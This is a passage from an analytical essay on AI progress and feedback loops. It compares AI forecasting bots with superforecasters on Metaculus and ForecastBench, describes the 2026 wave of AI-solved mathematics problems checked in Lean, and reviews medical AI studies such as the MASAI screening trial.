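Amodei sees the six-week delay as a real sacrifice, calling it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and Lifland are measuring different things, since six weeks can erase much of a company's lead over competitors while hardly changing when the technology arrives. In a comment on the post, RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This reduces R in the feedback equation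 for as long as they stay there.

Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland also favours limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research. Tadepalli's analysis supports such limits, since restricting experiments slows progress most if experiments account for much of that progress.

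### How well forecasters tracked the pace

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

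METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a later pilot survey, run with the institute, about the feedback itself. Participants estimated the probability that growth in effective compute, which combines training computation with software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. With three years left before that date, METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. This makes 8% look low, though the comparison is not conclusive because METR's estimate covers one company and uses a different measure.

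Specialists were surprised as well. In an earlier post for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. He thought a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely and calculated that even that would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, less than METR later estimated. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to become only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

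In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he too underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. He had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of the year, and it was 94% by September.

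These misses are not independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. A long list of bad forecasts may therefore reflect one mistake. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which works badly when the pace is changing. Company leaders had seen unreleased models and internal data, which probably helped them, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

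## AI forecasters against superforecasters

Superforecasters did badly at predicting AI progress, but they have a long record of accuracy on elections, wars and economic data. Comparing them with AI systems can be unusually fair, because both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers.

The term "superforecaster" comes from tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched in 2011. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Tetlock had already shown that supposed experts were poor at political prediction, and the tournaments showed that a small share of ordinary people were consistently good at it. These people started from base rates (how often similar things had happened before) and broke large questions into smaller ones. The company Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, chooses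 a similar group of professionals for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

### How Metaculus scores people and bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer some of the same questions as its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the early 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered a random sample of 99. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see what the professionals had said.

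Metaculus compares teams. Its bot team consists of the ten bots with the best total scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. Choosing the team on the shared questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual result / professionals' probability for it)

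Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. An average of zero over many questions means the teams did equally well.

### Six comparisons with professionals

Professional forecasters have beaten AI forecasters every time, but their lead almost disappeared in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score.

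| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur about 93% of the time.

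If the bots had got their average score on every question, then on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome an 80% probability, the bots would have given it about 65% in Q2 2025, 79% in Spring 2026 and 79.8% in Summer 2026.

The bots' scores got worse in the first half of 2025, although the intervals are so wide that their true level might have been around −15 in all four early seasons. Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025, and the bots did badly on them. This can't fully explain the poor results, because in Q2 2025 the bots scored −14.8 even on yes-or-no questions.

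Almost all of the improvement came between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, and Metaculus did not compare bots with professionals in between. By Spring 2026, the questions, the bots and the models behind them had all changed. The difference between spring and summer is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784).

The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, with about the same number of questions. This suggests that the two teams had begun to give similar probabilities on most questions, as well as earning similar average scores. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), although these samples are small.

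Individual professionals still tend to score higher than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Bots do better as a team because averaging their forecasts cancels some of their separate mistakes. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots undid the benefit, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

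### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about 50 or 60 questions per season. In the Summer 2025 Cup, a bot from the start-up Mantic placed eighth out of 549 contestants, according to a press report reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). No bot had reached the top ten before. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, warned that the sample of questions was small and most contestants were amateurs.

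A high place among hundreds of contestants can also reflect persistence, since the Cup ranks people by total score and many answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that a simple bot Metaculus had built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Cup, ahead of 97% of the field. It was also 33rd among the 54 contestants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

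Specialised bots have done better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander reports that people took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 20 August, near the end of the summer season, the bot laertes led with 661 points, the human benshindel was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

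De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the subject, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close. He says the Cup is more like an exhibition match than a strict test, which seems right, because a few questions can decide the top rankings.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench has far more questions, but its human forecasts are old. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and adds new questions regularly. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket and other forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events.

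In late 2025, superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's linear projection put parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The best of these systems, from a company called Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and uses one model to combine forecasts from several others.

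The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The case for parity is stronger for Cassi than for the other three.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. That was less surprising than the July result, since looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps on these questions. In July, Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

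The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the people and the newer systems answered different questions. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and that results may shift as more questions resolve. The systems' confidence intervals also overlap so much that the evidence is stronger for parity than for an AI lead.

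### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's reply a week later, *Not So Fast*, noted that AI developers had kept improving their systems, while the superforecasters' score came from a single exercise in July 2024. The claim of parity therefore relies on a fixed baseline. Even a perfect adjustment for question difficulty could not show how today's superforecasters would do on today's questions.

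Good Judgment also argues that the exercise understated how well superforecasters can do, because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss a question and keep revising their answers as news arrives. In randomised trials by the Good Judgment Project, teams consistently did better than individuals. A client deciding whether to replace a team of superforecasters with an AI system may learn little from a comparison that leaves out discussion and updating.

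The choice of questions matters too. Good Judgment takes its topics from people with decisions to make, and these topics often involve new situations with little data. Some of ForecastBench's market questions are much closer to the dataset questions. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can approach these with a sports database or climate records.

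Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes an institute survey in which superforecasters raised a further problem. Developers can enter many systems, and with enough attempts one will pass the human score by chance. If 20 systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters and each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above them through luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. The true chance would be lower because real entries answer many of the same questions, so their luck is partly shared.

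Good Judgment has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of AI, but these are serious objections. In the models' favor, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that ForecastBench compares one model with the median of a crowd. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part, and a median cancels many individual errors even if they never confer.

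The Metaculus results address part of the criticism. Metaculus's professionals make current forecasts on the same questions as the bots and can discuss them. In its July reply, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human results up to date and noted that the professionals had won every season by a large margin. The spring result, which Metaculus didn't publish until September, showed that the margin had almost disappeared. A frozen baseline is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for ForecastBench's result.

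Other parts of the criticism still apply. The Metaculus questions resolve within months, and only the forecast each side holds when a question closes counts. Neither test shows whether AI systems can match a team that follows a crisis for a year and updates its forecast as events unfold.

The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Alexander (2026) was still relying on the July result when he summarized the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November. Good Judgment warns that the result of another single exercise would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing competition with updates, longer time horizons and questions from real decision-makers.

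### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may be copying other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a chance of about 36%. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

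The company adds an example from the *Financial Times*, which tested an AI system on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system did only as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90. The Fed cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that complete certainty was justified. Still, the superforecasters departed from the market's estimate, which a system must do to correct the market's mistakes.

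*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much ForecastBench's forecasters improve on the market price. It analyses 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and compares 527 forecasters with a hypothetical copier that submits the price it sees. Scores are on the Brier Index, which converts Brier scores to a scale where higher is better and 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
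|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | about 50 |
| Institute's test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day the forecast is due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the institute's ordinary models were hardly better than guessing. When they were given the price, they would still have done better to submit it unchanged as their forecast. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly worse than the price they saw. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better.

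Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to read these two results without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters. The institute had singled out Cassi because it was already doing well on many of the same questions, so Cassi's result may still be partly due to luck.

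Cassi scores higher than it would by just copying the latest market price, so copying alone is unlikely to explain its score. Cassi may still start from the market price and adjust it, but the human forecasters could do the same. They saw the price on all 90 of their market questions, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The objection that AI systems copy the market is therefore strong against most systems on ForecastBench, but it does not clearly separate the best one from the superforecasters.

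Forecasters also have little room to stand out on the market questions, because half of these have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. On the 57 market questions from the human round that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The superforecasters' published index later fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months because the pool of questions had become harder, even though their forecasts had not changed. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable.

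### How much faster iteration contributed

Better general-purpose models explain a large part of the bots' progress. Metaculus runs its own bots with nearly the same instructions each season and changes the model behind them, which comes close to isolating the model's contribution. The best of these bots have been gaining about 0.9 points a month. But a newer model is not always better. OpenAI's o3, which powered the second-best bot in Q2 2025, still came fourth among the 65 Metaculus bots in Spring 2026. Extra reasoning helped more reliably. In all eight pairs where Metaculus ran the same model with more and less reasoning, the version that reasoned more scored higher.

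Bot makers also add scaffolding, software around a model that plans research, runs searches and combines forecasts. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that this lead equals about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Scaffolding mattered less before then. The best simple bot ranked second out of 96 in Q2 2025, then fell to 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 the following spring.

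By these figures, nine months of better models would have added about 8 points between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, and good scaffolding another 5 to 11, for a total of 13 to 19. The bot team gained about 19 points, with a margin of error of about 9. Better models and scaffolding could therefore account for most of the improvement, although the professionals may have changed too.

Good scaffolding depends heavily on search. In one live test, removing search from a system made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. No search provider was clearly better than the others, but bots that used more sources tended to score higher. Clever instructions matter less, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that they can't make a weaker model as good as the best ones.

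Training on the outcomes of past events worked well for Turtel and colleagues' small model but seems to have contributed less to the tournament results. Such training has brought small models close to larger ones from the previous generation, and in an experiment by Mantic it made an openly available model perform as well as Gemini 3 Pro on past questions. But hobbyists made most of the leading bots in spring. Among bot makers outside Metaculus who answered its survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* warns that the survey can't establish causes, because it compares 33 features across only about 42 bots.

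Forecasting bots have improved quickly even though forecasting gives slow feedback. AI companies trained better models, largely on other tasks, and bot makers could use them as soon as they came out. Metaculus lets bot makers change models and instructions during a season. Many also practise on MiniBench, a set of short-term questions that gives quicker results, and two thirds of the autumn winners reviewed their bots' logs by hand. People still help the bots improve, for example by noticing that a bot has confused thousands with millions.

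None of this shows how much iteration speed contributed on its own. The bots also answer quickly, which is a separate advantage, as it was for BoxMind. Alexander got a forecast about the common cold in five minutes for $8, and de Neufville says an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. A forecasting director at RAND, a research organisation that follows many topics in many regions, told the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' source that human forecasters there would need months to make even a first forecast on every question.

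### Whether people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will leave people far behind at relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess, where human limitations matter so much. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance, which limits accuracy, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. If they are right, faster learning will bring AI systems level with superforecasters but not much further.

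Some evidence suggests that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% lower than the models' for American football games and 6% lower for films' box office takings. If a crowd with money at stake can barely beat a model based on the home team and each side's record, perhaps nobody can do much better.

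Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues try to make it unpredictable. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, and few people would watch if they didn't. Forecasters can know more about world events in advance. In the sports data, the best forecasts beat always answering 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's professionals beat it by about 0.13, so they have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports study suggests is possible, though this alone doesn't show how much remains.

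To estimate what remains, Alexander uses a scale on which the best AI forecasters score about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then makes three guesses about where AI might stop:

| Assumption about AI's eventual gain over people | Ceiling | Forecast for an event that happens, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' gain over simple models in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
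| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, an elite team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Similar to the gap between top chess players and the best computers | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls these calculations rough and gives 70–30 odds that AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters. The chess comparison is the weakest, since a program can practise against itself millions of times and chess involves no chance. It shows only that people can be further from the limit of skill than they appear. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human back ahead, whereas computers can now give up 2.4 pawns.

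The disagreement partly depends on what counts as "meaningfully" better. Moving from 50% to 54% is worth about 8 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale (100 × ln(0.54/0.50) = 7.7), though it looks small for a single forecast. The other two ceilings are worth about 11 and 22 points. The highest would give AI systems roughly the same lead over the market that the professionals had over the bots in Q2 2025.

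### What results would decide it

Parity fits both views, because an AI system must match people before it can pass them. A clear AI lead over several seasons on geopolitical questions, against a team of trained people with simple tools, would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. A lead on share prices or car deliveries would not refute it. A lead of 8 points should show up quickly, because the margin of error was 3.6 points in spring and about 6 in summer. A lead of 2 points would be harder to detect, because Metaculus would need about 400 questions to bring the margin down to 1.8, even if the questions varied as little as they did in spring.

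The trend should also become clear fairly soon. If bots keep gaining 0.9 points a month and the professionals stay the same, the bots will lead by about 11 points after a year. If the score stays near zero for two years while the underlying models keep improving at other tasks, that would be good evidence for a ceiling. So far, the results from the two seasons of 2026 are consistent with both steady progress and none. At 0.9 points a month, the bots should have gained 3 or 4 points from spring to summer. They gained 1, with a margin of error of about 7.

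A flat score could also mean that both sides were improving, since professionals can use AI too. Metaculus could check this by comparing both teams with the same benchmark, such as the market price before either side forecasts. If both teams beat that price by a growing margin, there would still be room to improve. If neither did, a ceiling on accuracy would look more likely, although the market may also be improving as people use bots to trade on it.

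A ceiling on short-term questions might not apply to other kinds of forecasting. Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how a particular policy would affect crime. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems have probably improved but are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test and is also using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one decision and see what happens.

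## Mathematics, medicine and driving compared

Forecasters wait weeks or months to find out whether they were right, but there is rarely much dispute about the answer. Feedback is different in other fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes. Medical outcomes may take years to appear, and physicians often disagree about what a patient had. Drivers know at once when they have crashed, but injuries are so rare that a company has to cover millions of miles to measure how safe its cars are. AI systems have beaten people in some comparisons in each field, with the clearest lead in mathematics, where the feedback is also best.

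### Checking a proof by computer

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which can take years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until about 2006 to satisfy themselves that it was complete. Proof checkers such as Lean can do most of this checking. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The program always gives the same verdict on the same proof, and a model can't get credit for an argument that merely sounds right.

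Writing a proof in Lean can cost more than finding it. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that AI systems used an average of $110 of computing power to solve a problem and $940 to translate a solution into Lean, though the averages cover different sets of problems (nine and 49). Lean also can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, so a person still has to compare the two.

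A correct proof may not be new, either. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the literature already contained solutions. Records of human progress can also count old results as new. On a website that tracks Erdős's problems, 111 went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

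In mathematics, the feedback loop can be very short. One Sunday afternoon in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. According to Fortune (2026), verification was complete by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Feedback is especially convenient for the open problems Epoch AI has collected, because a custom program can check any proposed answer.

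### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

To find out whether AI was solving problems that mathematicians care about, Binder ranked open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008.

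| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate per problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Yearly rate per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

Mentions measure attention rather than importance or difficulty. But the solving rate rose about fortyfold or more at every level of the ranking, so a different ranking probably wouldn't remove the increase. Binder adds that the period would remain extraordinary even if several of the proofs were flawed. The AI results also don't come only from easy kinds of problem. Counterexamples, which some people had suspected were AI's main strength, make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of those by people over the past decade.

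The human figures describe mathematicians working mostly without AI before 2026, so they are in a sense a frozen baseline. That matters less here than in forecasting, because people had solved about 1% of these problems a year for half a century, and nothing suggests they were about to become 50 times as productive on their own. People also share the credit for some of the 2026 results. On 20 November, for example, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

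### Ruling out zeros of the zeta function

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results.

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. A complex number is a point on a plane, with a real part (its horizontal position) and an imaginary part (its vertical position). The zeros that interest mathematicians are the points where the function returns 0 and the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of these zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

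Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge of the strip, and the slivers narrowed further up. The model's 199-page proof shows that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so there are none below 1/8 either, and the two regions together make up a quarter of the strip.

The zeros matter because they determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below any number x, and the new result implies that the prediction is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the bound on the error is 10^21, or about 5% of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower the bound to about 10^12.

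The proof has a complete Lean version, which someone outside OpenAI has replicated. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what was intended. The proof introduces one new sieve (a technique for counting numbers such as primes) and otherwise combines two existing methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

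### Speed, ability and computing power

Iteration speed might explain these results in two ways. Quick checking lets developers train a model on enormous numbers of problems, and it lets the model retry after failed attempts at a single problem. Ability and computing power also matter, and no experiment has separated the effects of the three.

By the October release, OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, of which OpenAI considered 63% full solutions. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The procedure required no retraining between problems.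 A model that can settle a decades-old question in one short session is extremely capable, and running sessions faster would not make a weak model strong.

Running many copies helps explain why so many results arrived together. At three hours each, one copy would need about 16 months to attempt 4,000 problems, while 4,000 copies could finish in an afternoon. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each result took about 11 attempts' worth of computing, counting failures, or $1,100 to $11,000. Developers do not always disclose their failures. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that when OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, it had not revealed how many other problems it had tried.

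Computing power seems to matter most for the hardest problems. Binder estimates that a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, cost $2.7 million in computing, about 24,000 times the average for the other problems with data. OpenAI says the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

The best evidence for the importance of feedback is the difference in how well the same models do at different tasks. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scores, in August, a set of forecasts made in January. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but no AI agent had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. The frequency of model releases can't explain this difference, because both tasks use the same models. Wedding planning has no equivalent of Lean, and a developer can't rerun the same wedding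 a thousand times. Planned Obsolescence also notes that AI tends to find easily specified tasks easier. Fast, reliable feedback during training therefore probably contributed a great deal to the models' mathematical ability, even though solving a particular problem may take only one session.

Breadth of knowledge helps too. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a trick he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A human mathematician might never have come across both the trick and either problem.

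AI results are already supporting other AI results, as a compounding advantage would require. OpenAI's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other results in the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result. Mathematicians have barely begun to absorb the new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects them to find many uses for the ideas if they ever understand all 372 results.

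The list could still run short of unsolved problems. If those ranked 31 to 100 kept being solved at a rate of 62% a year, half of the remaining ones would be solved in a little over 13 months. The hardest might last much longer, and new problems will replace some of the old ones, but a list of famous questions can't measure acceleration for long.

### Slow answers and disputed diagnoses in medicine

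Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, and experts often disagree about the right answer. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 American pathologists to examine slides of breast tissue and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. The diagnoses matched the consensus 75% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. A model trained on one pathologist's labels would learn that person's mistakes along with their skill. If the model later disagreed with a label, its developers would have no simple way to tell which was wrong.

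The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how long it can take to get a reliable answer. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI system estimated the risk of cancer, sent most of the scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings.

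Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily better. A stronger test is how many women develop cancer between screenings, which suggests that the screening missed something. The researchers had to follow the women for two years to measure this. In January 2026, they reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AI-supported screening was therefore no worse by the trial's standard, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The result came almost five years after the first woman joined the trial, so the AI system was by then nearly five years old. The result is also for radiologists working with AI, so it can't show how the AI system would have done alone.

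### Written cases and real care

AI systems outperform physicians most on written cases, where feedback is quick because the diagnosis is already known. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The physician or AI system began with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, using OpenAI's o3 model, got 80% right, while the 21 participating physicians averaged 20% and spent more on tests.

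The physicians were generalists, and they couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. The journal also picks unusual and instructive cases, so the results are weak evidence about patients with ordinary complaints or nothing wrong with them. Still, these conditions alone can't explain such a large gap.

Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, had to gather information from people. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. Text chat favoured the chatbot, since physicians normally see and examine their patients.

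In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested diagnosis under conditions closer to clinical practice. Part of their study used the records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. Given only the information available when patients arrived, OpenAI's o1 gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, about two thirds of the time. Two experienced physicians reading the same records each did so about half the time. The records came from real patients and included untidy notes, but the model did not treat anyone, and the sample was small.

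The gains look smaller in actual care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt better afterwards. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study would have to be much larger, or follow sicker patients, to detect an effect on health.

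Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies, so the results probably understate what current systems can do on written cases. It is harder to know whether the newer models also improve patients' health, because a trial like MASAI takes years, while repeating a written test with a new model takes hours. A long career might not show whether a human physician improves patients' health either, since years in practice only weakly predict quality of care.

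### Updating an approved device

Regulators add another step to the loop. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical AI products before companies can sell them, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A company that retrains its model every week could therefore still wait months to release an updated version.

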